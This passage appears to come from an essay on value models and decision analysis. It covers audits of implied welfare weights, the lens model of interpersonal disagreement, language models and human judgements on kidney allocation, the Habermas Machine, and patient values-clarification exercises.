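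They then looked for the values that best reproduced the programme's ranking of 7,767 households, using this formula for how much the policy gains by paying household i:

Sᵢ = wᵢ (a + Σ bⱼ Δvᵢⱼ)

Δvᵢⱼ is the household's predicted gain on outcome j, and bⱼ is the value of that outcome. The constant a is the value of paying a household regardless of what changes as a result. The welfare weight wᵢ depends on the household's income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head.

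The formula must include some features that affect how much a household gains but not how much weight the policy gives that household. Otherwise, the welfare weights alone could account for any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, and assume that officials didn't care about these details for their own sake.

The poverty score ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than comparable non-indigenous households, but indigenous households also gained more from the payments, especially in consumption. After the researchers accounted for these larger gains, the implied welfare weight on indigenous households was about a sixth lower than on others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to a little over 20% lower. The ranking alone would therefore be poor evidence that the programme favoured indigenous households.

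The claim that the programme put less weight on indigenous households is less certain. Their weight becomes positive if the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if they use only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking, though in both cases it is still much smaller than the ranking suggests. So it is fairly safe to say that larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, but not that the programme disfavoured them.

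Officials' knowledge at the time matters even more. The estimates of who gained most come from surveys in 1998 and 1999, after the programme had started. Officials had designed the score to identify households with low incomes per person, and perhaps none of them thought about a weight for indigenous households. If they assumed every household would gain equally, then as far as they knew, they were favouring indigenous households by the full 60%. Björkegren and colleagues accept that implied values can differ from officials' values for this reason, and suggest that officials who see the results could correct the policy.

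Policy documents emphasised the health and education of poor children, yet the fitted model attributes less than 1% of the programme's value to its effects on health and schooling, about 45% to consumption and 55% to making the payment at all. The low figure for health and schooling does not show that the stated aims were insincere. Parents decide how to use the money, so the coefficient bⱼ on schooling measures only how far the policy's valuation of schooling differs from the parents' own. It could be close to zero even if both valued schooling highly.

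The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about whom such a programme should favour. They describe the residents' values as similar to those of the programme. Most household characteristics do change a household's weight in the same direction in both, but the size of the change can be very different. Having a head who had finished middle school roughly halved a household's implied weight in the programme, but reduced it by only about 6% in the residents' answers. The residents also put slightly more weight on indigenous households than on others.

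### The price of a year of life

An audit can also show that no consistent set of values explains a record of decisions. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

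Tammy Tengs and John Graham then examined 185 measures for which they had national figures. In Tengs's account for the think tank NCPA, screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of these babies went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and these controls were fully in place. Someone who made both decisions to get the most years of life for the money would have had to value a year at less than $236 and also at more than $5.4 million. All 185 measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1,230,000 years.

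The contradiction is hard to explain away by adjusting a few assumptions, since one figure is about 23,000 times the other. But this doesn't mean anyone considered a phosphorus worker 23,000 times as important as a baby, because hospitals, companies and several federal agencies made these decisions separately, and probably no one ever compared them.

The calculation also counts only years of life. Rules on toxic substances can protect ecosystems, and seat belts prevent injuries as well as deaths. Leaving out these benefits overstates what people paid for each year of life. The data also include proposals that agencies rejected, such as a benzene rule that would have cost $530 million per year of life. A high median for toxin control therefore partly reflects proposals that were never adopted.

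In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argues that the research rests on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. She also criticises Graham for encouraging people to think the data showed that federal regulation caused the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. The study's figures support the second criticism. Tengs attributes about 60,000 deaths a year to poor choices across all 185 measures, which include medical treatments such as heart transplants. Better choices among the 139 government regulations would have saved 117,000 more years of life, compared with about 638,000 for all 185 measures.

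### Language models and kidneys

Researchers can audit a language model by giving it the same cases that people were given. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should receive a kidney. The cases came from earlier experiments with people. In the first set of 14 pairs, the two patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants, and each model answered the whole set 60 times.

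When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people. But Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, which would make the coefficient of 0.8 in the hospital example negative.

A second set of cases tested how the models combined several features. It contained every possible pairing of eight patients who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were otherwise healthy or had had skin cancer. The 289 people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models did the opposite. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people might choose the older one if the younger one was both a heavy drinker and in poor health. An auditor can't work out from these answers the rate at which the DeepSeek models trade age against health, because no combination of the other features outweighed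 age.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with a listed range for the models of 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Part of this gap arises because the human figure combines many people's answers, whereas each model is measured individually. People who never hesitate but disagree with one another would also produce a figure like 17.3%. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would question a single model repeatedly, so it matters whether that model's answers match the spread of opinion among people. This is a fair reason to make the comparison, but it doesn't show that the models are less hesitant than a typical person.

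Better evidence comes from a version in which people and models could choose to flip a coin. People used this option across most of the cases, while the models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", but most of the models still almost always chose a patient. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

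Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on decisions from 132 people, 30 from each person. Before training, none of the models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but in over 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also picked a patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Someone using such a model for advice could get a firm recommendation in cases that most people would want to think about for longer.

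The hospital's record similarly omits how sure the committee was of each choice. If the committee thought two patients had equally good claims and picked one anyway, the record looks the same as if the committee had been sure.

### Asking about an unexpected weight

The hospital's analyst now has an implied exchange rate of 20 years, a written policy that allows five at most, and several possible reasons for the difference. The sensible next step is to ask the committee, and it may be easiest to ask about a particular pair of patients, such as a 60-year-old with dependants and a 45-year-old without. Under the model, the older patient has a 55% chance of getting the treatment, while under the written policy the younger one gets it.

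The members might say they were going by waiting times, and the analyst can then add these to the record and fit the model again. They might say that parents do better after treatment, which the hospital can check. If they say they think dependants should count for that much, they ought to change the written policy, or at least defend the difference in public. If the figure shocks them, they may want to change how they decide, though showing people a model of their own values can also influence what they say they value.

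The analyst would have to rule out the innocent explanations before making an accusation, and the record alone is rarely enough to do that. The analyst still has more reason to press for an explanation when a weight barely changes under different assumptions than when it changes sign, as the weight on indigenous households did.

*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that outsiders could also use audits in this way. A local organisation might audit a proposed plan for distributing vaccines and take the results to a public hearing, without needing the government's permission. Auditing the plan before it takes effect would give officials time to change it, although officials who expect an audit may start designing their plans to look good in one.

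Their own presentation of the results is less suited to starting a discussion. Their summary table for PROGRESA ends with "Egalitarian? No" and "Paternalistic? Yes", which a reader could easily take as a judgement on the officials who designed it. At a hearing, it would be more useful to ask why educated households received so much less weight, and whether the officials knew who would gain most from the money.

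## Explaining why people disagree

Two councillors who have studied the same five flood plans may still want different ones. One may doubt the engineers' forecast of how many homes a plan would protect. Or they may accept every forecast but put different weights on homes, money and wetland. Or they may have the same weights but apply them so inconsistently that each would reach different judgements if she repeated the exercise next week. These disputes look alike from outside, and the people involved are often wrong about what divides them. A value model helps people tell them apart because it keeps forecasts separate from weights, and because an analyst can measure how closely each person sticks to her own weights.

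### Two people with the same policy

Inconsistency is the cause that people are least likely to suspect. In 1965 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed that some conflicts come from the way people form judgements, even when their interests don't clash. To study this, researchers use policy capturing on two people who judge the same cases, which gives them a linear model of each person. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the "lens model equation", which splits the agreement between the two people into parts:

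r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

Here r is the correlation between the two people's judgements. R₁ is the correlation between the first person's judgements and her model's predictions, so it measures how closely she follows a policy that the model can express. R₂ is the same for the second person. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and it equals 1 when the policies are the same. C is the correlation between the parts of the two people's judgements that their models leave unexplained, which *Determinants of linear judgment* calls "error terms".

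The equation follows from treating each judgement as a model's prediction plus a leftover. If a person's judgements have a variance of 1, the model accounts for R² of it and leaves 1 − R². The usual fitting method makes the leftovers uncorrelated with every feature of the cases, and therefore with both models' predictions. The two people can then agree only because their models' predictions correlate, which gives the first term, or because their leftovers correlate, which gives the second.

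Suppose two councillors have identical policies (G = 1), their leftovers are unrelated (C = 0), and R is 0.7 for each of them. Their judgements then correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Two perfectly consistent people whose policies correlated at 0.49 would show the same correlation in their judgements, so an observer couldn't tell the two pairs apart by watching them argue. If the leftovers are pure noise, each of the first two councillors' judgements would also correlate with her own earlier ones at only 0.49. Dhami and Olsson use the term "false disagreement" for people who agree in principle but disagree in practice. The opposite, false agreement, can also happen.

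An R of 0.7 is high compared with the values found in one study. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which 16 insurance managers each judged 200 job applicants. When the researchers tested the fitted models on new cases, R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The judgments of two managers at the bottom of that range would correlate at about 0.20 even if their policies were identical.

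A low R can also mean that the model is too simple. A councillor might reject any plan that leaves more than 200 homes to flood, which a weighted sum can't express. If both councillors do this, their leftovers will be correlated. In the example, increasing C from 0 to 0.5 raises their agreement from 0.49 to 0.745.

Trying to agree can make people less consistent. In experiments by Berndt Brehmer, researchers trained two people separately to rely on different information, then had them make joint judgements. Their policies grew more alike, but they gave up their old policies faster than they took up a shared one. Suppose G, the similarity of their policies, rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while R, each person's consistency, falls from 0.9 to 0.67. Agreement stays at about 0.40, so two people who have made large concessions may agree no more than before. Brehmer and Hammond thought that such people tend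 to suspect each other of hidden motives, since they can't find any systematic difference to explain their disagreement.

### Negotiators who misread each other

In 1971 the Dow Chemical Company had a bitter three-month strike. Management and union later agreed to re-enact the negotiations for a study by Balke, Hammond and Meyer, which Doherty and colleagues recount. Three negotiators from each side, including both chief negotiators, formed three pairs. They rated 25 possible contracts that differed in length, pay rise, the use of operators and the number of strikers the company would take back. They also estimated how much weight they and their counterparts put on each issue.

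The weights the negotiators said they used did not closely match their ratings. They also estimated their counterparts' weights poorly, even though they had dealt with each other for years and were confident that they understood the other side.

Two of the pairs then saw graphs of the weights inferred from their ratings, and all three pairs rated the contracts again and tried to agree on them. Dhami and Olsson cite the study as evidence that such feedback can help people resolve conflicts faster, but with only three pairs it is closer to a demonstration than a test.

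Later evidence is mixed. In the research that Dhami and Olsson review, one experiment found that feedback made groups more consistent but did not increase their agreement. In another, sharing the feedback increased agreement but not accuracy. A third found that groups could outperform their most capable member, but these groups had feedback, a facilitator and computer support, so it is hard to say which of the three helped. More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, particularly in a dispute about values, where no later event will show who was right.

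Feedback has had some practical use. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which fines trucking companies, noticed that its investigators were setting different fines for identical violations. In 2005 a team that included one of Doherty and colleagues asked investigators from every region to set fines for the same cases, and fitted a model to each person's answers. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed, and had not known that they weighted criteria such as culpability and past offences differently. After several rounds of discussion and some field tests, they settled on a common formula, which the agency put on their laptops. Fines are more uniform now because everyone uses the formula, so the uniformity doesn't prove that the investigators changed their minds. But they did write the formula themselves after learning how they differed.

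### One number between two councillors

Suppose two councillors accept all the scores for the five flood plans and agree to weight cost and habitat at a ratio of 3:2. The first gives safety a weight of 0.6, and the second gives it 0.3.

| | First councillor | Second councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (safety / cost / habitat) | 0.6 / 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.3 / 0.42 / 0.28 |
| Value of keeping one home dry | €250,000 | about €71,000 |
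| Plan A | **65.2** | 46.6 |
| Plan B | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Plan C | 53.6 | **63.8** |
| Plan D | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Plan E | 57.6 | 54.3 |

The first councillor prefers A and the second prefers C. Before seeing the table, the first may have thought the second didn't care about flooding, and the second may have thought the first didn't care about money. In fact they both care about flooding and money, and disagree only about whether keeping a home dry is worth €250,000 or €71,000. They can discuss that by looking at what the last flood did to the people who lived through it.

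The table also helps show which facts would matter. The first councillor would switch from A to B if A left 70 or more homes to flood instead of the forecast 40. The second would reject A even if it protected every home, because its score would rise only to 49.6. A better engineering study of plan A could therefore change the first councillor's mind but not the second's.

B comes second for both councillors, 4.4 points behind A for the first and 2.4 points behind C for the second. It is an obvious compromise, since C scores 11.6 points below A for the first councillor and A scores 17.2 points below C for the second. But neither has to accept it. To the first councillor, B still means flooding 120 more homes in exchange for savings and wetland that she considers worth less. Her colleague's different weights may make her less sure of her own, but they don't show that hers are wrong.

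The analyst also cannot add up the two sacrifices and call B the least painful choice, because there is no basis for equating a point on one councillor's scale with a point on the other's. Averaging their weights would put B first, with 61.1 points to C's 58.7 and A's 55.9. But this assumes that each councillor should have an equal say over the weight, which is a rule about how councils should decide and has to come from outside the model. A different rule, majority vote, would choose A if five of nine councillors agreed with the first and four with the second. The two may still settle on B because they think meeting halfway is fair, or because they have to work together next year.

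Different weights can even make a deal easier when there are several issues to decide. Phillips describes a model of 28 issues in a negotiation between a company and its unions. On the length of the working week, whatever one side gained the other lost. But the two sides weighted the issues differently, so each could give way on the ones it cared about less, and the model could identify contracts that both preferred to their opening positions.

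### Asking experts about bullets

In 1974 the chief of the Denver police wanted to replace his officers' round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. The police argued that the old bullets too often failed to stop someone from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far more injury. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. The title of a bill proposed that year, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), named a type of bullet without specifying what the city wanted from its ammunition.

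Dawes tells the rest of the story in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, drawing on a 1976 article by Hammond and Adelman. Hammond and Adelman thought the officials were acting as poor ballistics experts and the ballistics experts as poor policymakers, so they split the work between the two groups. The officials named the criteria that mattered to them: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three.

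The ratings showed that stopping power depended mainly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depended on how deeply the bullet penetrated. A bullet could therefore stop people better without injuring them more, although much of the quarrel had rested on the assumption that it could not. The officials could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the one the chief had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

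The new bullet was better than the old one on all three criteria, so people could prefer it without agreeing on weights. Weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet dominated. Equal weighting was less neutral than it sounds, because the experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, and about two thirds of the weight therefore went to what was nearly a single criterion. An official who cared most about protecting police officers could reasonably have objected. Apparently none did, perhaps because everyone was satisfied with a bullet that improved on the old one in every way.

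### Leaving the facts unsettled

The British board that kept putting off a safer design for its product was also divided over facts. Phillips's decision tree gave the new design an expected value of £81.6m and the old one £77.2m. A smooth launch of the new design had a 60% chance and was worth £88.8m, so a troubled launch was worth about £70.8m, less than keeping the old design. A director who accepted the other figures but put the chance of a smooth launch below about 36% would have had good reason to vote against the new design.

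The new design stayed ahead unless all three changes were made together. No director believed all three, so the board didn't have to settle who was right.

This works only if each director's beliefs are kept together as a set. Suppose that three directors had each believed a different two of the three changes. Each director would have favoured the new design on their own figures, yet two of the three would have supported each change. If they had voted on the figures one at a time, they would have accepted all three changes and kept the old product, which none of them wanted.

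RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* examines experts' views of 15 gun policies in the United States. The experts fell into a permissive camp and a restrictive one, which appeared to agree on what gun policy should achieve but not on what the policies would do. The researchers believe that consensus will require more and better evidence about the policies' effects.

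Separating facts from weights shows where two people disagree, but it may not be enough to explain why. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* reports correlational and experimental evidence that people tend to form beliefs about risk that suit their values, including beliefs about what most scientists think of climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns. If experts do the same, a dispute that appears in a model as entirely a difference in forecasts could still have started with different values. The separation is still useful because events can prove a forecast wrong, whatever led someone to make it.

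### Models that contain reasons

The flood table doesn't show why one councillor values a dry home at €250,000. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a value model made of the things people think one should pay attention to in a particular situation. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate, but only the intimacy counts as a value in this sense.

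To build the model, a chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should answer a particular message. It helps each person state what matters in a short description called a values card. Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. Their judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to another that people judged wiser and records the context of that judgment.

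One message came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People may respond to it with slogans such as "pro-choice" or with the rule that she should follow her religious leader. On the cards, "pro-choice" might become helping her find actions that affirm her autonomy, and the rule might become helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience. A single reply could do both, so people disagree less than the slogans suggest.

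Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other people's values were ranked wiser than their own. Values held by women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts.

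These results are encouraging for a process that people have to trust, but they are participants' opinions of the process, and participants were asked only what a chatbot should say. Two people can agree that the girl should talk to someone older and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. If they disagree about whether a foetus has moral standing, their dispute is about who counts, and neither an expert on facts nor a comparison of advice will settle it. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their approach is not best suited to conflicts that are really about power, in which one side has to lose.

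They also designed the graph as a target that engineers could turn into an objective for training language models, though they left the training for later work. The graph could serve equally well as advice, since people can read the cards and see which considerations others found wiser.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to "thick models of value", structured models meant to separate values from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure, and to represent people's reasons for holding those values. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech because safety and dignity come first. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a model based on preferences records only that the groups rank free speech and limits on it differently, which makes a reasoned disagreement look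 like a difference in taste.

This is a fair criticism of the flood table. The first councillor may have spent a night on a roof, and the second may know that most of the homes are insured, but their weights show neither fact. An analyst can still ask about such facts, and seeing the two weights side by side is a good reason to ask. Thick models would also create a new source of conflict, because somebody has to decide what qualifies as a value and could dismiss one side's concern as a fad or the product of social pressure. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so it is too early to say how well it would handle a real dispute.

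### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to find statements that people on different sides can jointly endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions on a social or political question, and a language model drafts statements for the whole group. The system selects a draft using learned preference models, which predict how much the members will approve of each one. The members then criticise the selected draft, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

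The experiments involved 5,734 people, according to Tessler and colleagues. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the system's statements to those by human mediators in 56% of cases. They found the system's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but the system's and mediators' statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position. Groups that used the system became less divided, while groups that only shared their opinions did not. A citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's population had similar results.

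A lead of 56 to 44 is modest, but even matching human mediators would be useful if the system is cheaper. The drop in division is more interesting. It doesn't seem to have happened simply because members of a minority learned that they were outnumbered and moved towards the majority. People who only shared their opinions could learn that too, and their groups didn't converge.

The system combines the advisory use of a value model with its use as a target. The process is advisory because the people in the group are free to criticise or reject the statement. Within it, a learned model of their preferences is the target, because the system generates and selects statements with the goal of "maximizing group approval ratings", in the words of Tessler and colleagues.

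People can approve the same statement and still disagree about what to do. Both councillors would probably endorse a statement that the town should protect as many homes as it can afford to and restore wetland where possible, and then one would vote for A and the other for C. Maximising approval may lead a system to produce statements like this. Participants did rate its statements as more informative than the human mediators' statements, which suggests that it didn't win by being vague. But people can't tell from a statement they all endorse whether they were divided over facts or weights, so a council might want the flood table as well.

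*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. People who send their criticisms to a mediator may get a good statement and still not know each other any better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. The citizens' assembly supports the earlier experiments, but the same project produced both, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

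### Disputes that weights cannot express

Critics of value models can object that many disputes are about how to frame the question, or about things people refuse to trade off, and that expressing these disputes as weights misrepresents them. The objection is partly right, and a model can sometimes reveal the problem, such as when a councillor keeps preferring plan E even though it doesn't rank first under any set of weights.

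In one of Phillips's cases, medical experts were comparing imaging agents, which improve the pictures from a scanner. They agreed on the scores but not on the weights for eight criteria, because the right weights depended on the patient. Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient. They produced weights for that patient, but doubted that the model would be useful for others. They eventually described eight types of patient and agreed on different weights for each.

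A frame that leaves out what someone cares about is harder to repair. A Denver resident who thought the real issue was how often the police shot at people could not have expressed this as a weight on stopping power, injury or danger to bystanders. That resident might have accepted the new bullet as the best option available and still felt that the council had answered the wrong question.

Some refusals to make trade-offs are less absolute than they sound. From 2003, a British government committee compared nine ways of dealing with radioactive waste, some of which involved deep underground disposal. One member, Pete Wilkinson, a former chair of Greenpeace in the UK, had always said he would never allow deep disposal because all rock has cracks through which radiation would eventually escape. In the analysis, deep disposal came out ahead even when the weights came from different stakeholder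 groups, and all nine members agreed on it. Wilkinson told Phillips that he had changed his mind because all the other options were worse.

Wilkinson had been judging one option by itself, and he changed his view when he had to compare it with the others. But this anecdote comes from an advocate of the method, and Wilkinson had refused because he predicted leaks. The same comparison may not persuade someone who thinks that burying the waste would wrong future generations, however small the leak.

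An analyst can model a real refusal to trade one goal for another as a condition that every acceptable option must meet, without giving it a weight. Suppose one councillor will not accept a plan that lets more than 100 homes flood, and another will not accept less than 100 hectares of restored wetland. Only A meets the first condition, and only B, C and E meet the second, so no plan meets both. The councillors now know that arguing about weights is pointless. They could ask the engineers whether A could include another 20 hectares of wetland, or one of them could give way, or they could vote. If the analyst presses them for weights instead, they may well supply some, and the resulting table would show them disagreeing about how much wetland makes up for a flooded home, even though both had refused to make that trade.

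## Showing people their own values so that they can revise them

A person can learn from seeing her own weights, just as two councillors can learn from seeing each other's. She judges a set of cases, a program fits a model to her answers, and she looks at the cases where the model predicts a different choice from the one she made. She can change her judgement, change the model, or keep the judgement as an exception to a model she otherwise accepts. She then judges more cases and repeats the process.

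The method is similar to the audit of the hospital committee, but the auditor only wanted to know what the committee's values had been. Here, people see their own values and may decide that they were wrong.

### A surgeon at three in the morning

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that a surgeon in this position consult a model trained on hundreds of his own earlier choices.

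Suppose the model looks like this:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.08g + 0.6d + 0.1t)))

Here g is how many more years of life patient A would gain than patient B, and t is how many more years A has waited. The variable d is 1 if only A has dependants, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Patient A would gain 10 years, has dependants and has waited 2 years. Patient B would gain 25 years, has no dependants and has waited 6 years. The surgeon's first thought is to choose A. The model gives A a lead of −1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −1, so it predicts that he would normally choose B, with a probability of about 73%.

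He might realise that he was thinking of A's children, whom he met last week, and choose B. Or he might notice that one of the children is disabled and has no other carer. If he would want that to count for any patient, the model lacks a criterion and he should add it. If he still favours A but can't say why in general terms, he can keep the judgement and write it down as an exception. He learns little from one exception, but if he has five a year later and they have something in common, he has probably found another missing criterion.

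The prediction of 73% is fairly weak evidence of a mistake. If the model is accurate, the surgeon would choose someone like A about one time in four even when rested. A prediction of 99% would be a much better reason to stop and think, so he needs to see the probability as well as the patient's name.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call the goal of this back-and-forth "reflective equilibrium". John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for a state in which a person's general principles and her judgements about particular cases support each other. When they clash, she revises whichever she is less sure of. Someone who thinks a hospital should always save the most years of life might give up that principle after seeing that older patients would hardly ever get a kidney. Or she might keep it and decide that her discomfort about one older patient was only sympathy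 for a man she knew.

A fitted model is a poor substitute for a principle, though. The idea that equal needs deserve equal treatment has some appeal of its own, so it can count against a judgement. A weight of 0.6 on dependants has no such appeal. It summarises the surgeon's other choices, so it can only show him that tonight's choice doesn't fit them. To decide which to revise, he has to ask why dependants matter at all, which he can't learn from the model.

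Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that people can make their judgements coherent without making them any better. A surgeon who undervalues older patients in every case will get a model that does the same, and the two will agree perfectly. Rawls's fuller version, "wide" reflective equilibrium, partly answers this objection because it requires a person to consider rival principles and the arguments for them. A surgeon who compares his choices only with a model of those choices skips that step, unless somebody else presents the opposing arguments to him.

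### Predicting what a better-informed surgeon would say

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to remove some shared errors too. Their procedure begins by surveying the public, doctors and hospital administrators about which facts should and should not influence who gets a kidney. Researchers merge answers that mean the same thing, add considerations from moral philosophy, and ask new participants to check the list. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority wanted to ignore race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost everyone wanted to count urgency, waiting time and the chance of success. People disagreed about whether to count dependants, mental health and criminal records.

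Participants then choose between patients for whom these considerations conflict. Researchers infer the weights from these choices because people seem better at saying which things matter than how much they matter.

The last step is to correct the model so that it predicts what the person would say if he were informed, rational and impartial, which philosophers call the standpoint of an ideal observer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw on US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give participants different amounts of information, measure how their choices change, and use the difference to predict what an uninformed participant would say if he knew more. They could also hide patients' race, then check whether the model still gives otherwise similar black and white patients different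 chances.

I doubt that a surgeon could make much use of the corrected prediction alone.

 

If the corrected prediction differs from the surgeon's own choice, he can't tell whether he made a mistake or the researchers removed something he would defend. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that such cases can be hard to tell apart. A participant who gives great weight to a fact only when she sees nine facts about each patient may be confused, or the fact may matter more in combination with the others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also had not tested all the corrections they suggested. It would be safer to show the surgeon the prediction based on his actual choices first, and then what each correction changes.

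They also say that the surgeon can be more confident when the model's prediction matches his choice. This is true for errors peculiar to that night, but not for an error he makes every day, because the model has learned that error from him and will repeat it unless one of the corrections happens to remove it.

### People who built their own models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that transports donated food to organisations that can use it. Somebody has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the nearest one is often not the neediest. The groups affected by this decision were donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's employees, and participants from each group built models of how they thought donations should be allocated. Each model then served as its builder's vote on a common policy.

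Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Building the models also made participants more aware of how algorithms work and helped reveal inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions. These inconsistencies are the most useful result, since an organisation can correct them even if it never adopts the algorithm. The participants' confidence is harder to interpret. People may feel that a model represents them because it fits what they already believed, or because building it led them to adopt the beliefs it represents.

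### What values exercises ask of patients

Medicine has far more trials of this kind of help. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options for a treatment or test, and many include an exercise to help patients work out what matters to them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists the main types of exercise. In simple ones, patients might rank the features of the treatments, mark which pros and cons matter, or divide a fixed number of points among them. In "social matching", patients read about several characters who faced the same decision and pick the one they identify with.

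Other exercises force a trade-off. In a time trade-off, patients say how many years of life they would give up to avoid living with a condition. Someone who considers 18 years in full health as good as 20 years with the condition values each year with it at 18/20, or 0.9, of a year in full health. In a standard gamble, patients choose between living with the condition and a gamble that gives either full health or immediate death. If the two methods agreed, the same patient would accept the gamble only when the chance of full health was at least 0.9.

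Only some exercises use the answers to calculate which treatment fits best. Witteman and colleagues class these as multi-criteria decision analysis, the method the council used for its flood plans. An earlier review, *Clarifying values: an updated review* (2013), found that few exercises were designed with reference to any theory of decision making, and identified no single best way to design them.

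Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles on randomised trials, covering 43 exercises. The comparison groups had no exercise, only a description of the options, or only some encouragement to think about what mattered. The exercises reduced the share of patients whose choices conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or one patient in 25. They also reduced decisional conflict, which is how uncertain and torn people feel about a choice, by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient who did an exercise felt less conflict than about 58% of those who did not. The benefits are small, but the exercises are cheap. Some of the pooled results came from trials whose findings varied a lot.

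The 2024 Cochrane review of patient decision aids, by Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and reports larger effects. In 21 trials, people with a decision aid were 75% more likely than those with usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. In 55 trials, they scored about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale of feeling unclear about their values. But the review's trials tested the whole aid, including its information about the options, and patients who understand a treatment better will find it easier to see whether it suits them. Witteman and colleagues included only trials that tested the values exercise separately, so their smaller figures are the better guide to what the exercise adds.

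Patients can also choose in line with their values without feeling any clearer about them. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an exercise that adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers. Patients' choices matched their values better, but their perceived clarity and decisional conflict did not improve.

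### Why a match proves little

Suppose a man with a slow-growing tumour has to choose between surgery and regular monitoring. If a values exercise starts with the worry of living with cancer, he rates peace of mind highest and chooses surgery. If it starts with the side effects of surgery, he rates his sex life highest and chooses monitoring. Both choices match the values he stated, so researchers running a trial would count both exercises as successes, even though his choice depended on which concern the exercise raised first.

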